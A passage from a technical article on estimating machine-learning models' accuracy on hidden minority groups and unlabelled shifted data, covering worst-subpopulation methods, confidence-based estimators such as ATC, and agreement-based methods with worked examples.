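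Domino identified the known group in 36% of cases, 12 points more than earlier methods. But when the failure came from a spurious correlation, sorting examples by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. A model that relies on a shortcut makes many of its errors on the minority group, so the errors alone are enough to identify that group. However, a set of examples that share a true and predicted label has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so such sets aren't useful for estimating group accuracy.

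The main test also covered only the ten examples each method ranked highest in a cluster. Ten typical photographs may let a person recognise a shortcut, but they do not show that the rest of the cluster belongs to the group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security about groups the tools miss.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Instead of looking for particular groups, a developer can ask how badly the model does on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, let the user choose a set of attributes Z, such as age, race or location, that may define the subpopulations. The worst case is then

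W(α) = the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the data where μ(Z) is highest

where μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for examples with attributes Z. The loss can be the error rate, in which case 1 − W(α) is the worst subpopulation's accuracy.

In the invented example with 10,000 source examples, suppose Z records only whether an example belongs to the majority or the minority. The worst 5% is then the minority group, with 60% accuracy. The worst 10% also includes an equal number of majority examples, which raises accuracy to 79%, and the worst 20% has 88.5% accuracy. The same calculation can find the group size that meets a minimum accuracy. If the minimum is 80%, every subpopulation that makes up at least 10.6% of the data meets it.

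The answer depends heavily on Z. If Z described each example completely, including its label, the worst 5% would consist of all 390 errors and 110 correct predictions, for an accuracy of 22%. That subpopulation may not correspond to any group that could appear in practice. If Z left out the shortcut and everything related to it, the result would be close to the average of 96.1%.

The developer cannot observe μ(Z) directly, because the model is either right or wrong about each example. Li and colleagues therefore split the labelled data in two. They train a second model on one half to predict the loss from Z, and average its highest predictions on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results. The guarantee on the estimate's accuracy weakens as α shrinks, so it is weakest for the smallest groups.

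Li and colleagues tested the method on models that classify land use from satellite images, using labelled images from 2002–2013. Four models had similar accuracy, about 60%. Of these, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower loss on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016–2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate, with 56% compared with 51% for DenseNet IRM. On the African images from that period, CLIP WiSE-FT had 38% accuracy and DenseNet IRM had 31%. Li and colleagues had therefore identified the best model in advance without labels from the later period, but they did not predict its accuracy on African images.

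### Which groupings carry over to unlabelled data

All of these methods need class labels in the source data. They differ in what else they need and in whether they can sort unlabeled target images.

| Method | Needed besides labelled source data | Can it sort unlabelled target images? | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Spurious Attribute | some attribute annotations | by attribute only | retraining |
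| GIC | a second dataset with a different mix of groups | by attribute only | retraining |
| XRM | nothing | no | retraining |
| Perturbation sensitivity | nothing | untested | retraining |
| GEORGE | nothing | no, it clusters within each class | retraining and evaluation |
| Domino | a network trained on inputs paired with text | no, it uses the true label | evaluation |
| Worst subpopulation | attributes chosen by the user | by predicted loss, if Z excludes the label | evaluation |

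The last method can be used on unlabelled data because averaging the highest predicted losses requires only Z. The result is valid if the expected loss for each value of Z is the same in the target as in the source. As with Mandoline's slices, this assumption fails badly when Z is only the background and the proportion of waterbirds on land has changed.

A developer can therefore estimate accuracy for each attribute value in the target data, with the classes mixed together, or measure accuracy on full groups in held-out source data. The second option requires enough labelled examples in every group.

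### The minimum over many slices

Splitting the data more finely makes a failing group less likely to stay hidden, but it also makes the lowest measured accuracy less reliable. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 labelled examples into 20 slices of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on every slice. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The lowest of the 20 is on average nearly 1.9 standard errors below the true value, at about 82%. In 93% of such tests, at least one slice would measure 84% or lower, so a rule that no slice may fall below 85% would usually reject a model whose true accuracy meets it on every slice.

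The table gives the expected minimum for other numbers and sizes of slices, using a normal approximation and a true accuracy of 90% throughout.

| Number of slices | 50 examples each | 200 examples each | 500 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 82.1% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | 84.7% | 86.6% |

Sohoni and colleagues found that using too many clusters in GEORGE made the estimates overly pessimistic and unstable, so they removed very small clusters. Impure groups push the estimate up and taking the minimum across groups pushes it down, but these errors won't necessarily cancel.

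One remedy is to find the worst slice on half of the labelled data and measure its accuracy on the other half. In the example with 20 equal slices, the second measurement would average 90%. This method can still miss the true worst slice if noise in the first half makes another slice look worse, and each half contains only 25 examples per slice.

Label-free estimators have a related problem that more data may not solve. Even with enough target images to make sampling noise small, an estimator can be too high on some slices and too low on others. Taking the minimum tends to select the slices where it is too low.

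### Finding shortcuts that nobody had listed

All the groups in Waterbirds and CelebA come from a shortcut researchers already knew about. Listing shortcuts in advance is harder for vision-language models, which answer questions about images and learn from vast collections of pictures and text. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started with a model's errors and worked back to the shortcuts.

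OpenAI's GPT-4o incorrectly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. When asked which of these errors a spurious correlation might explain and what the misleading feature was, it identified 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, the model might answer that the weather is rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining.

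To test each explanation, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. The 124 remaining shortcuts form the SpuriVerse benchmark. In 37% of them, the most prominent object in the scene distracted the model from the relevant one. In another 33%, the model relied on objects that often appear together, such as by labeling a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

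Some of the 124 may be flukes, because ten images give a noisy measurement. A model that was right half the time with or without the feature would still show a drop of 30 points or more in 13% of such tests. If three such models answered independently, at least one would show such a drop about 34% of the time. Choosing the largest of several noisy differences exaggerates a failure, just as choosing the lowest-scoring of several slices does.

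Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from early 2025 or before. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the models scored between 23% and 51%, while random guessing would score 41%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. Part of this gap may arise because the questions about the generated images are harder. Comparing images with and without the feature would control for difficulty, but the researchers had already used this difference to select the cases, so a fair measurement would need newly generated images.

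The search required knowing the correct answer to each of the 55,911 questions. It could find a shortcut only if the shortcut gave a wrong answer on some image in the original benchmarks. If every umbrella in those images had appeared in the rain, GPT-4o's reliance on umbrellas would have produced correct answers and left no errors to investigate.

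## Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

The least compute-intensive way to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled target examples is to use the model's confidence in its own predictions, which requires no second model or further training. Three common estimators of this kind are average confidence, difference of confidences, and average thresholded confidence (ATC). By the impossibility result, each needs an assumption about the shift. All three rely on the assumption that confidence has much the same relation to correctness in the target as in the source, which often fails on minority groups.

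### Average confidence and difference of confidences

Average confidence is the simplest of the three:

estimated accuracy = mean of conf(x) over the target examples

If the mean confidence is 0.87, the estimate is 87%. The estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, however, often even on source data. Difference of confidences therefore starts from the measured source accuracy and adjusts it by the change in confidence:

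estimated accuracy = source accuracy + (mean confidence on target − mean confidence on source)

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on the source, and 87% mean confidence on the target. Its confidence falls by 8 points, so its estimated accuracy on the target is 82%. This estimate is correct if accuracy falls by the same amount.

Garg and colleagues mistakenly present both formulas as estimates of the error rate. Mean confidence estimates accuracy, so the estimated error rate is one minus mean confidence, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write it in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Taken literally, the printed formula for difference of confidences would increase the estimated error when the model became more confident.

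Developers often adjust a model's confidence before using either estimator. The usual method is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z_k for each class k, and the probabilities come from dividing these scores by a number T, the temperature:

p(k, given x) = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

A higher T pulls the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 4, for example, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. The developer fits T on labelled source data, and can do so by choosing the value at which mean confidence equals accuracy. The two estimators then give the same number, because there is no gap between source confidence and source accuracy for difference of confidences to correct.

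Temperature scaling uses one temperature for the whole dataset, so it cannot raise confidence on the majority group while lowering it on the minority group, where the model may stay overconfident.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC replaces the mean with a count. It has three steps:

1. Compute a score for every source example, with higher scores for more confident predictions.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on the source.
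3. Take the share of target examples that score at least t as the estimated accuracy.

In the invented example of 10,000 source examples with 390 errors, t lies just above the 390th lowest score. If 300 of 2,000 target examples score below t, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

Garg and colleagues tried two scores. One is the confidence itself. The other is negative entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the classes:

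score(x) = sum over all classes k of p(k, given x) × log p(k, given x)

Negative entropy reaches its highest value, zero, when one class has all the probability. With three or more classes, it can rank examples differently from the maximum probability. Probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 have the higher maximum, but 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have the higher negative entropy (−0.74 against −1.03), because the third class has almost no probability.

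With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, neither the choice of score nor temperature scaling changes ATC's estimate. ATC depends only on how the examples are ranked, and the ranking is the same in every case. With more classes, Garg and colleagues usually got the best estimates from negative entropy after temperature scaling. But on artificially corrupted images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, temperature scaling raised the mean error of the negative-entropy version from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

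Since only the order of the confidences matters, ATC can work on a badly calibrated model. A network whose confidences all lie between 0.99 and 1 still gives a usable ranking if the examples it gets wrong tend to rank near the bottom.

### The balance that ATC requires

ATC does not need to identify which predictions are wrong. On any set of examples,

share above the threshold = (right and above) + (wrong and above)

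true accuracy = (right and above) + (right and below)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the estimator's error exactly:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (wrong and above) − (right and below)

The estimate is correct when confident mistakes are as common as unconfident correct predictions. The choice of threshold guarantees this on the source as a whole, but not on any one part of it, let alone on a target that consists mainly of one part.

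In the invented example, suppose 100 of the 390 least confident examples come from the minority group and 290 from the majority.

| Group | Examples | Errors | Below the threshold | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 190 | 290 | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Minority | 500 | 200 | 100 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 390 | 390 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

ATC estimates average accuracy exactly but overestimates accuracy on the minority group by 20 points. That group has 100 more confident mistakes than unconfident correct predictions. The imbalance is reversed in the majority group, but that group is so large that ATC underestimates its accuracy by only one point. If the target data were divided equally between the groups, ATC would estimate 88.5% accuracy, while the true accuracy would be 79%.

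The minority estimate would be right only if exactly 200 of the 390 least confident examples came from that group. If confidence were unrelated to group or correctness, about 20 of them would come from the minority, and ATC would give the source average of 96% for that group too. A larger source sample would not help, because the imbalance comes from how the model distributes its confidence.

### A case in which ATC is exact

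Garg and colleagues proved that, in one simple model of a shortcut, ATC estimates accuracy correctly however strong the spurious correlation is in the target. Their model has two features. The invariant feature always has the same sign as the label, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature is also +1 or −1 and usually matches the label.

For a concrete case, let the size u of the invariant feature be uniform between 0.1 and 1.1, and let the spurious feature match the label in 90% of the source. The classifier gives the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5:

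score = 1 × (invariant feature) + 0.5 × (spurious feature)

The model predicts the sign of this score. Its confidence, 1 / (1 + exp(−|score|)), increases with the score's absolute value, so a threshold on confidence is equivalent to a threshold on the absolute score.

For majority examples, the two features agree, so the absolute score is u + 0.5, which lies between 0.6 and 1.6, and every prediction is correct. For minority examples, the features conflict. The score in the direction of the true label is u − 0.5, which lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so the classifier errs whenever u is below 0.5. This is the case for 40% of minority examples, so the source error is 10% × 40% = 4%.

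ATC needs a threshold with 4% of the source examples below it. No majority example has an absolute score under 0.6, so only minority examples fall below a threshold lower than that. A minority example has an absolute score below t when u is within t of 0.5. That interval has length 2t and u has a range of length 1, so a fraction 2t of minority examples fall below the threshold. Minority examples are 10% of the source, so setting 10% × 2t equal to 4% gives t = 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.55.

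The minority examples with u between 0.3 and 0.7, which are 40% of the group, therefore fall below the threshold. Half of them are errors. The other errors, with u between 0.1 and 0.3, lie above it, but an equal number of correct predictions, with u between 0.5 and 0.7, are counted as errors. If the minority's share of the target is m, the true error and the estimated error are both m × 40%, so both are 40% when the target is all minority.

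The general proof uses the same steps. Let γ be the smallest size of the invariant feature, and suppose that both weights, w_inv and w_sp, are positive. The least confident majority example has an absolute score of w_sp + w_inv × γ, and the most confident error has at most w_sp − w_inv × γ, so every error is less confident than every majority example. A threshold rising from zero therefore passes all the errors before it reaches a majority example. It stops when the number of examples below it equals the number of errors, so all the examples below it are from the minority. The share of the minority below the threshold then equals the minority's error rate, and changing the minority's share of the target changes the true error and the estimated error by the same factor.

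Average confidence and difference of confidences both fail on this example. After temperature scaling matches mean confidence to the source accuracy of 96%, both methods estimate minority accuracy at about 74%, but the true figure is 60%. Garg and colleagues found the same contrast when they varied the strength of the spurious correlation in a simulation.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same, so a developer who knew the groups could count the errors on labelled minority examples. ATC gives the same answer without identifying the minority examples, but it still needs enough of them, because the sampling error in the theorem shrinks with the square root of their number. The proof also assumes that the model makes no errors on the majority. In the invented 10,000-example case, the model makes 190 errors on the majority, and some of its correct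 majority predictions may also be among the least confident.

### When the minority itself changes

ATC can fail in the same toy model if the minority examples change. Suppose the invariant feature becomes weaker in the target, as if the birds were harder to make out, so that u is uniform between 0.1 and 0.6. The classifier still errs when u is below 0.5, as it now is for 80% of the minority. With its threshold of 0.2, ATC still counts examples with u above 0.3 as errors, and these are 60% of the group. It therefore estimates an accuracy of 40%, while the true accuracy is 20%.

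| Range of u in the target | True minority error | Estimated minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 100% | 0% |

Garg and colleagues warn that shrinking the range makes ATC too optimistic. In this example, a moderate reduction does no harm because the balance holds as long as the range extends to 0.7. If the range shrinks further, the estimated accuracy rises while the model's actual accuracy falls. In the last row, the spurious feature outweighs the invariant one so heavily that the model gets every minority example wrong with confidence above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 100%.

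### How confident models are in their minority-group errors

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured this on real datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, while studying a different problem. In selective classification, a model withholds any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. If most of the model's mistakes have low confidence, raising the threshold should make the remaining predictions more accurate.

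Averaged over all groups, this happened on each of their five datasets. The worst groups behaved differently:

| Dataset | Task | Effect of a higher threshold on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | fell |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | sometimes rose slightly, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray | sometimes rose slightly, sometimes fell |
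| CivilComments | toxic online comments | sometimes rose slightly, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | rose, but more slowly than in other groups |

On MultiNLI, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. ATC treats confident predictions as a stand-in for correct ones, but on CelebA's worst group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

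Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence, measured from zero for an even guess, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. On all five datasets, the worst group had an excess of large negative margins, which are confident errors. They also proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, a higher confidence threshold raises accuracy if the model is initially right at least half the time, and lowers it otherwise. So confidence is least useful on the groups with the lowest accuracy.

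The margins also suggest how far off ATC might be. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's margins had roughly the same distribution as the average, but shifted towards negative values. Suppose the margins in the invented 10,000-example case follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that majority accuracy is 98% and minority accuracy is 60%. About 111 of the 390 least confident examples then come from the minority, so ATC estimates its accuracy at 78%. A shift of this kind in a small group's margins is enough to produce an 18-point overestimate.

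Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues also tested models trained with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the group where it is currently highest. These models had much more similar margins across groups. If the margins were identical, a threshold that balanced the two kinds of mistake on the whole source would balance them in every group, and ATC would be exact for each group. But this training requires group labels, which often make an estimator unnecessary, and the models for which ATC should work best also have the smallest gaps between groups to detect.

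### Measured errors in 2022 and since

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier estimators on many kinds of shift, two of which are relevant to hidden groups. For CivilComments, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments and estimated its accuracy on 18 subsets defined by whether a comment mentions a particular demographic identity. The second, BREEDS, is a set of tasks built from ImageNet in which the classes are broad categories and the target data can contain subtypes absent from training. The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of examples on which two separately trained networks differ.

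| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments identity subsets | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, unseen subtypes | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS Entity-30, unseen subtypes | 26.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| BREEDS Living-17, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26, unseen subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

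The BREEDS figures are for DenseNet-121, an image network, and for ATC with negative entropy, the best version of ATC on these targets. ATC was clearly the best of the four methods, but its errors were still large. When the target contained new or corrupted images of the subtypes used in training, its errors on the four BREEDS tasks were between 4 and 10 points.

Garg and colleagues also tried to improve difference of confidences with labelled data. They fitted a line relating its estimates to true accuracy on shifted images of familiar subtypes, then applied that line to images of unfamiliar subtypes. This correction reduced its error on Living-17 from 24.3 to 13.7 points. ATC with maximum confidence had an error of 10.1 points there without any labelled target data, and it also beat the corrected estimator on two of the other three tasks. The exception was Nonliving-26, where the corrected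 estimator had an error of 18.1 points and ATC had 19.4.

Neither benchmark measures worst-group accuracy. Each CivilComments subset mixes toxic and harmless comments, so its overall accuracy can hide a failure on the toxic ones. The BREEDS subtypes are new to the model, but the benchmark isn't designed to make a shortcut conflict with the label. Strong spurious correlations seem to make accuracy harder to estimate, since *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current estimators fail on subpopulation datasets that have them.

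Later work helps explain the BREEDS errors. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five kinds of network on BREEDS and other datasets and recorded accuracy and confidence on seen and unseen subtypes. They did not test accuracy estimators, but their figures are enough to calculate two. The table shows both for ResNet-50, without temperature scaling.

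| Dataset | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Estimate from average confidence | Estimate from difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 82.3% | 79.9% |
| BREEDS Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 84.4% | 80.2% |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 71.8% | 67.7% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 76.2% | 63.6% | 82.9% | 72.5% |

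Difference of confidences does much better than average confidence on iNaturalist, where the network was already overconfident on familiar species. On the other three datasets, both estimates are too high by about 20 points or more, because confidence fell by only 9 to 16 points while accuracy fell by 30 to 39.

Confidence can fall further than this for the same drop in accuracy. Su and colleagues blurred and otherwise corrupted images of the seen subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen ones. Corruption lowered its confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 points for unseen subtypes. An estimator tested mainly on degraded images can therefore look better than it will be on sharp images of unfamiliar things, and a photograph of a waterbird in a forest can also be sharp.

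Recalibrating on the seen subtypes reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. The ranking of predictions by confidence also got worse. The chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction was more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the datasets, and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Temperature scaling cannot repair the ranking in general, and with two classes it cannot change it at all. The unseen subtypes were missing from training, whereas minority groups are usually just rare, so the effect may differ in size for them.

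### Separate thresholds for each class

If one threshold hides differences between groups, an obvious remedy is to use several. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit one for each predicted class. For class j they choose t_j so that, among the source examples that the model assigns to class j,

share with confidence above t_j = share that the model classifies correctly

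The method then compares each target example with the threshold for its predicted class. Difference of confidences and temperature scaling have similar versions, with a separate correction or temperature for each class.

Li and colleagues tested these on two image collections in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, and on skin lesions photographed at several institutions. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's mean error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, or from 4.5 to 2.9 with temperature scaling. Difference of confidences improved less, from 10.4 to 9.8. When the target contained only the two rarest classes of one collection, the class-wise versions lowered the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be of much use.

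Li and colleagues describe networks as underconfident on rare classes and overconfident on common ones. This fits with the confident errors that Jones and colleagues found on minority examples. When a network mistakes a rare class for a common one, it is predicting the common class, and its confidence in such predictions is too high.

The same thing happens with a shortcut, even if the examples are also sorted by background. With the training proportions of Waterbirds, there are 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land. If a model classifies all the landbirds and 34 of the waterbirds correctly, it predicts "landbird" for 3,520 of these birds and is wrong about 22 of them. ATC therefore sets the threshold for this combination of background and prediction so that only 0.6% of the examples fall below it. If the 22 errors are the least confident of the 3,520, ATC gives the correct 61% for a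 target made up of waterbirds on land. If they are as confident as the rest, it gives 99.8%. Finding out which of these holds requires checking the labelled waterbirds on land, which also gives their accuracy directly.

A threshold for each true group would avoid the mixing, but a developer cannot apply it to target images without knowing their labels. Li and colleagues offer a "group-wise" version, in which several classes share one threshold. It is designed to need fewer labelled examples when classes are small, and it merges classes instead of separating them by background. They intend their method mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and advise users to make sure that the population has not changed. When confidence may no longer indicate correctness, they recommend labelling a small sample of target images.

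### Correcting for the proportions of the classes

Another correction uses the proportions in which the model predicts each class. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, begin by explaining why average confidence is so often too high. Suppose every target example is assigned a label, with a penalty of one minus the probability that the model gives to that label. Assigning the model's own predictions gives the smallest mean penalty, which equals the error rate that average confidence implies. Average confidence therefore in effect assumes that the examples have the labels most favourable to the model.

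Lu and colleagues' method, confidence optimal transport, adds the constraint that the assigned labels must occur in the same proportions as in the source. If 30% of source examples belong to a class and the model predicts it for only 10% of the target, some examples must take that label at a higher transport cost. The estimated error is therefore at least as high as the estimate from average confidence. A second version applies a threshold to the costs, as ATC does to confidences, and its estimation errors were up to three times lower than those of earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Zang and colleagues have since adapted both versions to radar, where changing background echoes can make a detector overconfident.

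The constraint helps when the target has the same class proportions as the source, but a target made up of a single minority group contains only one class. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, whereas every image in a target of waterbirds on land does. Suppose a model classifies all of these target images correctly and with full confidence. Confidence optimal transport must still assign 77% of them to the landbird class and count them as errors, so it estimates an accuracy of 23% when the true accuracy is 100%. If the model instead recognised only 23% of the waterbirds and was certain that the rest were landbirds, its predictions would match the source proportions and the estimate would be 100%, although the true accuracy would be 23%.

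## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A model can be highly confident in its mistakes, so its own probabilities are limited evidence of its accuracy. Comparing it with other models trained for the same task adds evidence, because when two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how often the models make the same mistakes.

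### The disagreement rule

The simplest method is to train the same network twice and estimate the copies' error rate as the share of unlabelled inputs on which they disagree. This is not guaranteed to work, because two models that each err on 10% of inputs disagree on none of them if their errors are identical, and on 20% if they never err on the same input.

In practice the two figures are often close. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 100 copies of an image network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied how the copies differed from each other.

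| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Model copies trained on the same images agree slightly too often, so the rule overestimates their accuracy by about three points. They are still the practical choice, because training copies on separate images requires splitting the labelled data.

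These figures are for test images from the same distribution as the training images. Jiang and colleagues also tried the rule on pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, training on one style and testing on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the rule held approximately except from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

### The two-class case

With two classes, it is easy to work out what the rule requires. Let both models have the error rate e, and let b be the share of inputs on which both are wrong. The models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Each is wrong alone on a share e − b of the inputs, so

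disagreement = 2 × (e − b)

This equals e only if b is half of e. The rule therefore holds only if, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. The table shows what happens otherwise for two models that each have 60% accuracy, as in the invented minority group.

| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | Disagreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
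| 40% (independent errors) | 48% | 52% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 16% | 84% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The estimate is eight points too low when the models' errors are independent, and too high when the models share most of their errors, as they may when both rely on the same shortcut.

The rule cannot hold when the error rate is above two thirds, because two models that are wrong that often must share more than half of their errors. One of the Waterbirds networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%. Two networks with that accuracy could disagree on at most 42.6% of the group, so the rule would estimate their accuracy at 57.4% or higher.

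### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues attributed the rule to a form of calibration. Suppose a developer retrains a bird classifier many times and records, for each photograph, the share q of the retrained copies that classify it as a waterbird. The copies are jointly calibrated if, for every q, a share q of the photographs with that value show waterbirds.

Take all the photographs with one value of q. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such a photograph if one says waterbird and the other landbird, which has probability

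q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

Waterbirds make up a share q of these photographs, and a single copy misclassifies each with probability 1 − q. Landbirds make up the remaining 1 − q, and the copy misclassifies each with probability q. Its error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate at which two copies disagree. At q = 0.8, for example, both rates are 32%. Because the two rates are equal at every q, they are also equal on the whole dataset.

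With more than two classes, expected disagreement equals expected error if the copies are calibrated on average over the classes. If they are not, the gap between the two is at most a particular measure of calibration error. This bound is loose. For the copies in the first row of the CIFAR-10 table, the gap was 1.2 points and the bound was 4.4.

Disagreement exceeds error on many inputs and falls short of it on many others, but the differences cancel over the whole dataset. This rules out the simpler explanation that every input is either so easy that all copies get it right or so hard that each copy guesses, because disagreement would then equal error on each input. The differences may not cancel within a minority group, just as ATC's two kinds of mistake may not.

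The condition also has to hold on the target data, and checking this requires target labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the argument circular for this reason, since a developer with those labels could measure accuracy directly. They trained 25 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and a shifted dataset with the same classes. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on the shifted data, so the theory's guarantee is weakest for shifted data with high disagreement, where a developer most needs it.

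But disagreement still rose almost in proportion to error in their experiments, so it can be informative without calibration. *ODP-Bench* also found that calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Yet agreement ranked models better on RxRx1 (rank correlation 0.979, against 0.926 on ImageNet-R). However, the disagreement rule's accuracy estimates on RxRx1 have been off by almost nine points on average.

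### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy without requiring the two to be equal. It builds on an earlier finding, called accuracy-on-the-line, that when many models are plotted by source accuracy and target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer who knew the line could estimate any model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line directly requires target labels.

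The points fit a line better after a probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, so it is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large part of the remaining errors. Going from 98% to 99% raises the probit by 0.27, about as much as going from 50% to 60%.

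A simple case shows why the probit is a natural scale. Suppose the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means, in any number of dimensions, and each model separates them with a linear boundary through the midpoint. The probit of a model's accuracy is then the distance from a class mean to the boundary, divided by the class's standard deviation in that direction. If the shift to the target distribution multiplies the distance from each mean to the midpoint by α and every standard deviation by γ, the probit of every model's accuracy is multiplied by α/γ. A plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, both on the probit scale, therefore puts all the models on a line through the origin with slope α/γ.

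Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line can break if the centres move in a new direction or the spread changes shape. A reversed shortcut moves the centres in a new direction, because the background part of each centre changes sign while the bird part does not. How much accuracy a model loses then depends on how heavily it relies on the background.

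Baek and colleagues plotted agreement in the same way, with one point for each pair of models. Across more than 20 shifts and hundreds of neural networks, they observed three regularities:

1. When source and target accuracy lie close to a line, source and target agreement do too.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When accuracy does not lie close to a line, neither does agreement.

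The table gives some of their fitted lines. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and is 1 if every point lies on it. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets made to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set. fMoW contains satellite images, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

| Target | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
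|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| fMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

Small differences between the accuracy and agreement lines can matter. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line for CIFAR-10.2 gives a target accuracy of 83.6% and the agreement line gives 87.6%, although both lines fit almost perfectly.

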